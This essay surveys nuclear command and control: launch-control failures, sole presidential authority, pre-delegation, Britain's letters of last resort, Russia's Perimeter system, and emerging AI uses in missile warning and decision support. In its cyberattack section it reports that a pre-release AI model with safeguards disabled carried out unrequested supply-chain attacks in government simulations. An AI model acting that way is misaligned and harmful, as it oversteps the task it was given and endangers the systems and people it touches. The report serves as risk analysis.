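On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force said it could still have launched them, but NBC News' *Glitch disrupts Air Force nuke communications* reported Blair's view that the missiles were "not launchable" and that the back-up computer system could not have fired them either.

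Nothing launched, so negative control held in the simplest sense. But crews who can't communicate with a missile can't tell whether someone is tampering with it, or send a command to block a launch. Positive control did worse. The five control centres are supposed to back each other up, but a common-cause failure made them all lose contact with the same 50 missiles at once. The 2010 failure makes it hard to accept an officer's claim, in Wiese's article published some years later, that there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system".

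A more alarming accident occurred on 9 March 2022, when an Indian Air Force unit mistakenly fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It came down near the town of Mian Channu and killed nobody. Two days later India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the air force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found they had departed from standard procedures.

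India's BrahMos launch was an accident involving a conventional missile, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear forces. Nothing made public suggests that BrahMos crews needed a code from higher command. The case shows that procedures alone offer little protection when one unit has everything it needs to fire. An unlock code held outside the unit would probably have prevented the launch, whatever mistakes the crew made.

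Once the missile was in the air, no lock in India could help Pakistan's officers, who were tracking a real missile from a nuclear-armed rival. Pakistan waited and did not retaliate, but waiting might have been harder during a crisis or if several missiles had come at once.

### An authentic order can still be wrong

These codes and keys do not check whether the president's decision to launch is right. Knight-Boyle notes that launch officers in their bunkers have effectively no information about why an order was given, so they cannot judge it. They have to assume that more senior people have judged it.

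Those people are the officers in the war room and the head of Strategic Command. Robert Kehler, a former head of the command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly to order a strike, he would ask what was happening and whether vital national interests were at stake. Officers must refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal.

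Feaver, the political scientist behind the always/never dilemma, separates cases in which the president wakes up the military from cases in which the military wakes up the president. Kehler's questions belong to the first kind, where there is time to ask them. After a false alarm, the officers best placed to object have just told the president that missiles are coming. The law would not help much either. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner at the Pentagon, told Knight-Boyle that he would consider a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians legally proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. If the warning were false, the strike would save nobody, but the lawyers would be relying on the same warning as the president when they judged whether it was proportionate.

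### The case for and against sole authority

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on the military. Generals chose the targets and drafted the order for the atomic bombings of 1945, and President Truman took personal control only after Nagasaki. In 1948 he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop an atomic bomb, and that September the National Security Council adopted the principle as policy. The weapons had no locks then, so keeping them in civilian hands was the only way to enforce the policy.

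The usual justification today for letting the president order a launch alone is that waiting for a second official could make the country lose its chance to retaliate. Knight-Boyle adds that giving an unelected official a veto would be constitutionally doubtful, and that a defense secretary is a weak check on the president who appointed them. The secretary's current role is also unclear. Lewis and Tertrais cite one former Pentagon official who told Congress that a launch order passes through the secretary, and a former secretary, William Perry, who said that it can bypass the secretary entirely.

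Critics warn of the danger of relying on one person. Wellerstein (2020) describes doubts about the arrangement based on human fallibility in general as well as the character of any particular president. Senior officials have twice been worried enough to improvise a check on the president. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from President Nixon. Around January 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if President Trump gave such an order. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to stop one. Weaver is not very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but he sees little protection against one who behaves erratically in a war, when legal justifications are easier to find.

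The critics' best argument is that the need for speed does not justify the president's sole authority over a first strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that situations requiring an immediate decision are the exception, and that in most others the president could involve more people.

Some other countries involve more than one person in the launch decision, at least on paper. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that Pakistan's launch council has to reach consensus and that British defence officials who think an order wrongful can appeal to the monarch. War on the Rocks finds that leaders in parliamentary systems are generally expected to decide collectively, even where the prime minister could legally decide alone, while France and Russia are closer to the American model. Pakistan's rule is the hardest for defenders of sole authority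 to explain, since it requires consensus even though Indian missiles could reach the country in minutes. But nobody knows whether the council could meet during a real attack, or whether its members would contradict the army.

Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement while nuclear weapons exist, because every alternative has drawbacks that decision-makers are unlikely to accept. This is more convincing for retaliation than for first use, where it seems too pessimistic because delay is much less dangerous and her objections to a second approval are mostly legal and political. But a mistaken launch on a false warning would look like retaliation to everyone involved, so a rule that restrained only first strikes would not stop it.

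## Retaliation when leaders or communications are lost

If only one person can order a nuclear strike, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing that person or cutting the links that carry the order, which strategists call decapitation. It tempts an attacker because a country has far fewer leaders and transmitters than warheads. The physicist Ashton Carter (1985) reported in *Scientific American* that some analysts were calling the United States a "paper tiger" that could not retaliate once it lost its command structure.

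Carter also described fears about electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field deflects the electrons, which makes them give off a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics across a continent. In July 1962, an American test 400 km above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away.

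A president who expects to lose the ability to retaliate has a strong reason to launch on warning, so a good back-up also protects against mistaken launch. Suppose that launching at once gives a 95% chance of successful retaliation if the attack is real, and that waiting gives a chance r. If a mistaken launch and a failed retaliation are equally bad, and q is the chance that the warning is correct, launching at once is better only when

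q × (0.95 − r) > 1 − q, which means q > 1 / (1.95 − r).

In an example with invented numbers, the president should be at least 69% sure that an attack is real before launching if the command system is fragile (r = 0.5), and at least 95% sure if it is robust (r = 0.9). Anyone who thinks a mistaken launch is the worse outcome will want more certainty in both cases. But the back-up helps only if the president trusts it, and most ways of raising r give someone else the means to launch.

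### Command posts in the air

The main American command posts are in the Pentagon and at Strategic Command's headquarters in Omaha, and an enemy knows where both are. From February 1961 to July 1990, Strategic Air Command therefore kept an aircraft called Looking Glass in the air around the clock, with a general on board who could take command of its nuclear forces.

Two types of aircraft do this work now. The four E-4Bs are converted Boeing 747s with conference rooms for the country's leaders, shielding against nuclear effects and the ability to refuel in flight. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one is always airborne. Portfolio's *Bejelentették* (2024), a Hungarian news report, says only that at least one is always on alert, which fits the Pentagon's description of an aircraft ready to take off within minutes. The difference matters in a surprise attack from a nearby submarine, because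 an aircraft on the runway might not have time to take off and the president might not have time to reach it.

The Navy's 16 E-6B aircraft relay orders to submarines and serve as back-up launch posts for the Minuteman missiles, so more people could take part in an unauthorised launch. Keeping the unlock codes away from missile crews helps prevent unauthorised launches, but the codes are useless if everyone who holds them is dead. Some copies must presumably be stored where an attack would not destroy them, and each extra copy needs guarding.

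### Signals through sea water and from space

Salt water conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves, and high frequencies fade much faster than low ones. In typical sea water, a signal falls to 37% of its original strength at a depth of about 250 / √f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz.

| Signal | Depth at which 37% remains | Strength left at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| FM radio, 100 million Hz | 2.5 cm | Practically none |
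| Very low frequency, 20,000 Hz | 1.8 m | 0.4% |
| Extremely low frequency, 76 Hz | 29 m | 71% |

Navies mostly use very-low-frequency radio to reach submerged submarines, which receive it through a long wire trailed near the surface. The waves are about 15 km long, so the transmitters on land are very large and easy to find. The US Navy's E-6B aircraft can transmit from the air instead, flying in tight circles with a wire several kilometres long hanging below it. From 1989 to 2004 the US Navy also ran extremely-low-frequency stations in Wisconsin and Michigan. These could reach submarines at much greater depths, but they took minutes to send a few letters, so they were mainly used to tell a submarine to come up for a longer message.

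If submarines can still receive orders hours after an attack, leaders lose most of the need to decide on retaliation before the attack lands. This weakens negative control only slightly, because crews gain no authority to launch on their own and American crews still need a code from outside the submarine. But the code requirement makes the radio link more important, since those crews cannot fire until they receive it. Submarines also avoid replying, because a transmission might reveal their position, so commanders may not know whether an order arrived.

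Hardened satellites provide another route for messages. The United States launched six Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites between 2010 and 2020. They are shielded against radiation, use narrow beams that are difficult to jam, and link directly to each other, so a message can cross the world without passing through a ground station that may have been destroyed. As a last resort, the Emergency Rocket Communications System would have sent up a rocket to broadcast launch codes. Cortino and Murphy date the system to 1961, and the United States retired it in 1991.

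### Who decides if the president is dead

American law passes the presidency to the vice president, then the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet. This keeps the decision with one civilian, so it does little to weaken negative control. But somebody has to find the successor, establish that everyone ahead in the line is dead or unable to serve, and explain options the successor may never have seen. That might be possible in hours but is very hard in minutes. Even a peacetime emergency can cause confusion. When Reagan was shot in 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that he was in control at the White House, although three people were ahead of him in the line of succession.

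Pre-delegation avoids the search for a successor by giving authority to people already at their posts. According to Burr (2001), who edited the declassified instructions, Eisenhower began in the mid-1950s by allowing commanders to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. In late 1959 he approved wider instructions for top commanders to retaliate, as the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) revealed.

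The order to Strategic Air Command, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, set two conditions for its central case. A nuclear attack on the United States had to have "in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and it had to be impossible to reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A radar warning alone would not have met the first condition. On paper, this made pre-delegation less vulnerable to false alarms than launch on warning. The equivalent *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also told the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets, a safeguard that missiles do not offer.

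People who were under attack and cut off, or thought they were, had to judge whether the conditions were met. Communications can fail for ordinary reasons. In November 1961, a relay station in Colorado broke down and cut Strategic Air Command off from both NORAD and the Thule radar. Strategic Air Command responded by putting its bomber crews on alert.

Pre-delegation for air defence was riskier because it required fighters to have nuclear weapons ready. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory and Soviet fighters went after it. According to slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), which draw on Sagan's research, American F-102A fighters carrying only nuclear weapons took off to protect it. Nobody in Washington could have stopped a pilot who decided to fire, whatever the pilots' orders were.

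Eisenhower's instructions delegating approval for nuclear strikes apparently stayed in force under Kennedy and Johnson. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that presidents up to Reagan delegated this authority in some circumstances. In 1998, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of the delegation still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). There is no good public evidence about today's arrangements.

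### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the captain of each of the country's ballistic-missile submarines. Each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe, and the Navy destroys it unread when the prime minister leaves office. A captain opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that neither the prime minister nor a nominated deputy can give orders. The full list of checks a captain must make first is secret, but the historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

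The prime minister's options are said to be retaliating, holding fire, placing the submarine under an ally's command, or leaving the choice to the captain. Only the last is true pre-delegation. With the others, the prime minister decides in advance and the captain judges whether the conditions for carrying out that decision exist.

The letters allow a prime minister who receives an uncertain warning to wait, because a submarine can spend days finding out what has happened and still retaliate. An enemy can't count on escaping retaliation without knowing what the letters order. The arrangement relies on the captain interpreting silence correctly, and no outside code is known to prevent a launch if the captain and enough of the crew are mistaken. That risk seems tolerable for a submarine, which has time to listen for many signals, but it would be much worse for a missile base expecting destruction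 within minutes.

### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet Union went further towards automation with Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand". The best account of how it works comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who served on the Soviet General Staff and worked on its command systems. A reader who had known him quoted the key passage of his 2003 book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, in a comment on Ryabikhin's essay. Together with Ryabikhin's description of the missiles, it gives this sequence:

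1. **Activation.** The leadership sends a special code, a preliminary authorisation, to a heavily protected radio command centre.
2. **Checks.** The centre must have lost all communication with the leadership. Different types of sensor must also have reliably reported nuclear explosions. Yarynich mentions visual and seismic sensors, and Schwartz and Horowitz add radiation and air pressure.
3. **Decision.** If all the conditions hold at once, the crew in the centre can prepare and send the launch order.
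4. **Broadcast.** Command missiles of a type called 15A11, adapted from the UR-100 ICBM, take off and transmit the order in flight to the surviving silos and submarines.
5. **Stand-down.** If no evidence of explosions arrives within a certain period, the system returns to its original state.

Russia has officially confirmed that Perimeter exists, and the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty. Some smaller details are uncertain, including its starting date. The Russian defence ministry gives 1986, while IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, relaying an article in *Wired*, gives 1985. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) mentions former Soviet officials who said that the system was perhaps developed but never put into operation. The 2011 statement contradicts them, but a missile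 commander would have a reason to make it even if it were false.

Sources disagree mainly about whether a machine can make the decision to launch. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that Perimeter would trigger ICBM launches automatically, and Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed claim that its central component runs on artificial intelligence software. Yarynich wrote that the system "has no capability for preparing a launch order automatically" without the crew. He told the reader who quoted him that full automation had been an early idea and that he had argued against it.

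These accounts may partly describe different stages of a launch. Ryabikhin writes that Perimeter can bring about a strike even if the people at the missile units are dead, which implies that some missiles launch on the broadcast signal without a local crew. A human decision in the bunker, followed by automatic launches elsewhere, would fit both his account and Yarynich's. Yarynich's account of the Soviet design deserves the most weight because he worked on the system. But he died in 2012, and in 2020 Putin told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command system, so nobody outside Russia can be sure that the crew still has the same role.

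A leader who receives an uncertain warning can activate Perimeter and wait instead of launching, confident that retaliation will follow if the attack is real. A false radar track alone could not meet the system's conditions, because it would not produce nuclear explosions. Yarynich argued in the *Wired* article that this made Perimeter a restraint on hot-headed Soviet leaders as well as a threat to the United States. His argument seems good, provided the leaders trusted the system and had not already decided to launch on warning.

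Once Perimeter is activated, a few officers underground can start a nuclear war while knowing almost nothing about what has happened. Sensors can detect an explosion but can't show who caused it or why. An accident with a Russian weapon, or a single missile fired by mistake, could coincide with a communications failure during a crisis. The only safeguard against a mistaken launch would then be the crew's own doubts, but a crew that doubted too readily would defeat the system's purpose. Perimeter might also respond to a limited attack on Moscow by launching every nuclear weapon Russia had left.

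### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India's published doctrine of 2003 lets only a political council chaired by the prime minister authorise nuclear use, but it also mentions "alternate chains of command" for retaliation. The details are secret. India has traditionally kept many warheads apart from their missiles, which slows a launch and makes unauthorised use difficult. Submarines reduce that protection because they have to carry complete weapons on patrol.

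Pakistan says its National Command Authority keeps central control, and it has never acknowledged pre-delegation. Its short-range missiles make the claim of central control harder to believe. They are meant to stop an Indian armoured advance, so they may have to be near the front, where Indian forces could overrun them or cut them off before a launch order arrived.

North Korea has made the most explicit threat. A law it adopted in September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the command system. A conventional strike near Kim Jong Un might be enough, because the text does not require the leader to be dead or any nuclear weapon to have exploded. "Automatically" probably refers to standing orders for officers, as there is no public evidence of a machine that could launch the strike. The law is a response to South Korea's open plans to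 target the North Korean leadership. It may discourage such an attack, but it also means that a mistaken report of one could lead to nuclear use.

### Do automated threats work?

North Korea had a reason to publish its law, because a threat can deter only those who know about it. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out. Their reasoning comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared a nuclear crisis to two drivers heading for a collision. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window makes the threat not to swerve believable. A leader who gives up control over a launch might gain the same advantage.

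The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia invades Estonia. All participants first read a vague warning from Putin to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, then an explicit threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system that was already switched on would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected such an attack.

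The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public. After the vague threat, 35% thought a Russian nuclear strike more likely than not if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Automation raised the average estimated chance of a strike by about 12 percentage points. With automation, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% without it. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, toned down the wording, removing a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Automation still increased belief in the threat, but its effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

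In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament read all three versions:

| Average answer from MPs | Vague threat | Explicit threat, human launch | Explicit threat, automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

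The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

This is modest evidence that automation could help a country that wants to intimidate others. The difference among MPs is small, and a survey cannot reproduce the pressure a cabinet would face. The scenario also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. But a real government would struggle to prove this, since software that launches automatically looks much like software that waits for a person. Little can be inferred from the results about Perimeter, because it is meant to respond to nuclear explosions on Russian soil, whereas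 the imaginary system would start a nuclear war in response to conventional aircraft.

In the first experiment, the public samples also rated accidental use about 13 points more likely with automation. That fear may make the threat more effective, but it reflects a real loss of negative control. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system of its own, because hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave too little time for people to decide. Such a system seems a poor choice for a country with submarines at sea, because more dependable links to those submarines would also preserve its ability to retaliate, while leaving a person able to call off the strike.

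### Attacks on the command system itself

An attacker could disable parts of a nuclear command system without using nuclear weapons. Anti-satellite missiles, jammers and lasers can threaten the satellites that carry warnings and orders, and precise conventional missiles can reach radars and transmitters. Such an attack might not be aimed at the nuclear forces. American warning satellites also help defend troops against short-range missiles, and the hardened communications satellites carry conventional military traffic as well as nuclear orders. In a war over Taiwan, for example, China could attack these satellites to win the conventional fight, and the United States might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, named this danger "entanglement" and analysed it in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018).

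Governments have tried to deter these attacks by threatening a nuclear response. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on command and warning systems among the non-nuclear acts that might justify a nuclear response. In 2019, Ryabikhin was relieved that Russia had rejected a proposal to treat any attack on its warning system as a sign of an impending nuclear strike. The following year, Putin signed a policy that allows nuclear use if an attack on critical sites would undermine Russia's ability to respond with nuclear weapons. Russia did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones hit the Armavir radars in 2024. That is reassuring, but one strike by a country without nuclear weapons is limited evidence of how Russia would respond to a series of strikes by the United States.

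Cyberattacks are harder to assess because they may leave no visible damage. Ryabikhin considers Russia's command network safe because it has no connection to the internet and filters its power supply, but he calls the early-warning system "quite open" to attack. Cortino and Murphy warn that American upgrades rely increasingly on internet-like networks that may not have been proven in wartime conditions. Isolation helps but isn't complete protection, as the Stuxnet program showed when it damaged Iranian centrifuges at a plant cut off from the internet.

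A weakness in a nuclear command system can also tempt an enemy to exploit it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who had a way into the enemy's nuclear command system used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this access launched a nuclear attack. Cutting an enemy's communications is especially dangerous if their loss is a condition for retaliation, as it is for Perimeter and the British letters.

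AI systems became much better at cyberattack in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards switched off carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). These results do not measure the chance of breaking into an isolated military network. An attacker would first need a way in, perhaps through a supplier or a maintenance laptop, and would then face old, specialised equipment that outsiders cannot practise on. The supply-chain result is still relevant because even an isolated system needs new software and spare parts from outside. No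 published test settles how much AI would help with the rest of such an attack.

### Replacing the American aircraft and satellites

The American equipment that must survive such attacks is old, and its replacements are late or still years away. The Navy plans to replace the E-6B with the E-130J, a version of the C-130J propeller transport. It accepted the first unmodified airframe on 15 October 2026 (Coughlan, *US Navy Accepts Next-Generation Aircraft To Modernize Strategic Communications*). In November it ordered three more test aircraft for $1.13 billion, bringing the total to six, and the work is due to finish by January 2030 (UA.News, *US Navy allocates $1.13bn for three E-130J aircraft*, 2026).

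The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in July 2026 that the decision to begin producing the E-130J had slipped by about a year. The auditors blamed the difficulty of integrating the mission equipment, which an independent assessment had warned about in September 2024. Contractors were having to make the existing equipment lighter so that it would fit the smaller aircraft. The programme office said it was on track but gave the auditors no documents to support this, according to 45eNord.ca's *Le nouvel « avion Doomsday » de la Marine a été retardé* (2026). The Navy eventually wants 31 E-130Js. They will fly lower and slower than the jets they replace, but they can use smaller airfields, which makes them easier to disperse, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Hải quân Mỹ tiếp nhận máy bay C-130J đầu tiên* (2026).

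The E-130J will not take over the E-6B's role in launching Minuteman missiles, so the Air Force has to provide for that separately. Geekweek's *AI na pokładzie samolotu dnia zagłady* explains that Congress has withheld some Air Force operating funds until it receives a plan for keeping an airborne command post. If the E-6Bs retire before a successor is ready, the missile force will lose its back-up launch system.

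The E-4B should reach the end of its service life in the early 2030s, but Portfolio reports that work on its successor, the E-4C, will last until 2036. The Air Force has asked for $2.2 billion for the E-4C in fiscal 2027, 23% more than the year before, according to Mail.ru's *ВВС США запросили $2,2 млрд*. The Air Force has also ordered AI agents for the programme but has not disclosed what they will do.

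In July 2025 the Space Force chose Boeing to build the first replacements for the hardened satellites under a $2.8 billion contract, with delivery expected from 2031. The new satellites will carry strategic communications, while a separate programme serves conventional forces. An enemy could then attack the conventional satellites without cutting nuclear links, but an attack on the strategic ones would be much harder to explain as anything other than an attempt to cut those links.

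## Where AI enters the chain from sensor to leader

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command equipment just as the Pentagon is trying to speed up its use of AI. In January 2026 it announced a strategy for doing so across all military functions, which Machi (2026) described in *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy*. It is hard to say how much of this has reached nuclear command, partly because people use "AI" for four kinds of software that work very differently:

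- Rule-based automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote out in advance, such as an instruction to raise an alert when a hot spot moves faster than a certain speed. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why.
- A trained classifier learns from examples instead. Engineers give it recordings of real missiles and of false alarms, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until it can tell them apart. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, so it can be hard to explain.
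- A language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans.
- An agent is usually a language model with access to other software, so that it can carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one.

Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that AI in NC3 has so far been narrow, with each tool doing a single job. Planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can follow and verify, which favours rule-based systems.

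| Stage | What the software takes in | What it gives out | Public status in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Data from infrared satellites | Probable missile tracks, with doubtful ones marked or removed | Rule-based software in use; machine learning also in use, according to a contractor |
| Data fusion | Feeds from many sensors, perhaps with intelligence reports | One combined picture, with alerts | In use at NORAD; a more ambitious tool at the proposal stage |
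| Intelligence on an enemy's preparations | Images, messages and reports | Objects found, unusual activity, summaries | In use for conventional war; any nuclear role undisclosed |
| Network defence | Records of network traffic and faults | Warnings of intrusions or breakdowns | Work under way |
| Drafting of options | The president's aim, intelligence and the state of the forces | Draft plans for officers to check | In development |
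| Targeting | New intelligence about targets | A revised target list | Only discussed |
| Transmission of orders | The order and the condition of each link | A route for the message | Only discussed |

### Detecting and tracking missiles

Warning satellites produce far more false tracks than real ones. Space Force staff were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). Staff routinely sort through these raw tracks, and almost none becomes an alarm like those of 1979 and 1980.

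A team at Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, proposed a trained classifier to reduce the number of false tracks. False Track Reduction using Machine Learning uses dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. The idea won $3 million in an internal competition in 2022, and the defence company Northrop Grumman developed the software. In a trial with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event.

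If it did as well in service, false tracks would fall from about 6,500 a month to 1,300, or from one every 7 minutes to one every 33. There would still be about 240 false tracks for each real event.

The claim that the software discarded no real missiles is harder to judge. If the trial had the same mix of tracks as daily operations, only about 83 of the 100,000 tracks would have been real missiles. Software that discarded 3.5% of real missiles would still have about a 5% chance of keeping all 83. The trial may well have included more, but Sodders gives no breakdown.

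It is also unclear what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders describes software that reduces the number of false events operators see, but John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would still present a doubtful track to the operator to decide. An operator who never sees the rejected tracks cannot catch a mistake, but having to look at all of them reduces the time saved. The software might instead rank the tracks, which would roughly fit both descriptions.

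The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by the end of March 2025, and *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (Reim) also expected it to enter use that year. Neither the Space Force nor the company appears to have announced either step, so the software's present status is unknown. Northrop Grumman's product page, *Ground Systems*, still calls it a "concept" and advertises a 70% reduction. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) reports only that the company was developing it in 2024.

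There is better evidence that machine learning is used in FORGE, a larger system that processes data from the missile-warning satellites. On 23 September 2025, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new FORGE processing software for operations. In its announcement, Space Operations Command mentioned speed, accuracy and more automation, but not AI. But Matt McHugh, an executive at the developer, SciTec (2025), said in remarks carried by Space War that the system had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and could detect stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer. In a later release, SciTec said it was using machine learning to process data from satellites in all orbits in real time.

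A company selling software has an obvious reason to advertise AI, and neither statement identifies which decisions a trained model makes. But if both are broadly right, machine learning has been part of American missile warning since at least September 2025. Stengel argued for the Northrop software on the grounds that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, which may also create more work for a classifier.

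Agahi describes two further proposals. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or check sensor readings for odd patterns that suggest broken equipment.

### Combining the data

At NORAD, a tool called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner report that the data used to stay in separate systems, which kept NORAD from seeing it all together, and that operators can now assess threats faster.

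The Pentagon wants to go much further. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, issued a call for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with a deadline of 24 September 2026. The software should combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, distinguish objects flying close together, and attribute each event to a particular country or weapon. Its alerts must include a confidence score, the software's reasoning and the origin of the data.

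The alerts could go to an analyst, who would have to act on them. They could also support "human-on-the-loop" work (the call's term), in which a person supervises and can step in but the process does not wait for approval. Or they could feed automated systems directly. The call includes a request for links that let the software pass its results to other machines "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows".

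The call does not mention nuclear command, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project as missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. But missile defence and nuclear warning rely on some of the same satellites and radars. If the tool worked well, officers on a warning conference would presumably want its assessment too, and AI could then come to inform a nuclear decision without anyone having decided that it should.

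The results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. In Blair's timetable, warning teams have three minutes to make their first report. Five seconds is less than 3% of that, so faster computing alone would not give a president much more time. A larger saving would require analysts to reach a judgement sooner or be left out.

The project is at an early stage. Companies first have to demonstrate their software in an unclassified test environment. But a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition.

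### Watching for an enemy's preparations

Intelligence analysts look for signs that a country is getting ready to fire missiles, such as mobile launchers leaving their bases. What they find affects how likely leaders think an attack is before any alarm sounds (the prior probability *p* in Bayes' rule).

Trained classifiers already help with this kind of work in conventional operations. The Pentagon's Project Maven, set up in 2017, uses computer vision. Military AI analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) say the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. According to Agahi, it greatly reduced the time needed for targeting.

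Language models could enter the chain less visibly. An analyst might use one to summarise reports for a purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons, and the summary might then be included in an assessment that nuclear planners read. Shanahan, a retired general, considers this a more immediate and underestimated risk, because the people making the decision may not know that AI shaped what they were reading. In September 2025 he judged the models of the time too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that help develop nuclear options.

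Shanahan also worries about software that could find and track another country's mobile missiles and submarines. If the software worked, that country could no longer count on those forces surviving a first strike, and would have more reason to use them early.

### Defending the network

Scharre and Depp write that work on AI has continued in NC3 cybersecurity. They give no details, but such tools typically learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command suggested something similar at a public discussion in March 2025, which Trevithick (2025) covered in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. She added that software could use data on past faults to predict when equipment would need maintenance.

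This seems the least controversial use so far, since the warnings would go to technicians rather than the president. It would become more dangerous if the software could disconnect a suspicious communications link without human approval, because it might cut off a missile crew during a crisis.

### Drafting options and choosing targets

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". A month later he said that if a president told him what he wanted done, he would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He wanted software to speed up work such as processing surveillance data and checking the status of his forces. He said he did not want anything like the computer in the film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war.

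Cotton's example does not fit a launch on warning very well, because planners have already written the options for that case and, in Blair's timetable, the president hears them within about a minute. Faster drafting would help more in a regional war, when a president might ask for a strike that nobody had planned. But a president who knows that staff can produce a new plan in two minutes may also ask for one during the seven minutes available to decide on a launch on warning, when officers would have almost no time to check it.

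Strategic Command made the aim official in its statement to Congress in March 2025. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes the passage, which says that the command "will use" AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", while keeping a human in the loop. The statement also mentions a need for data scientists and describes opportunities "to bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that adoption was still incomplete. Mishra and Reiner see a clear change from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised new technology for displaying and analysing data but did not mention AI.

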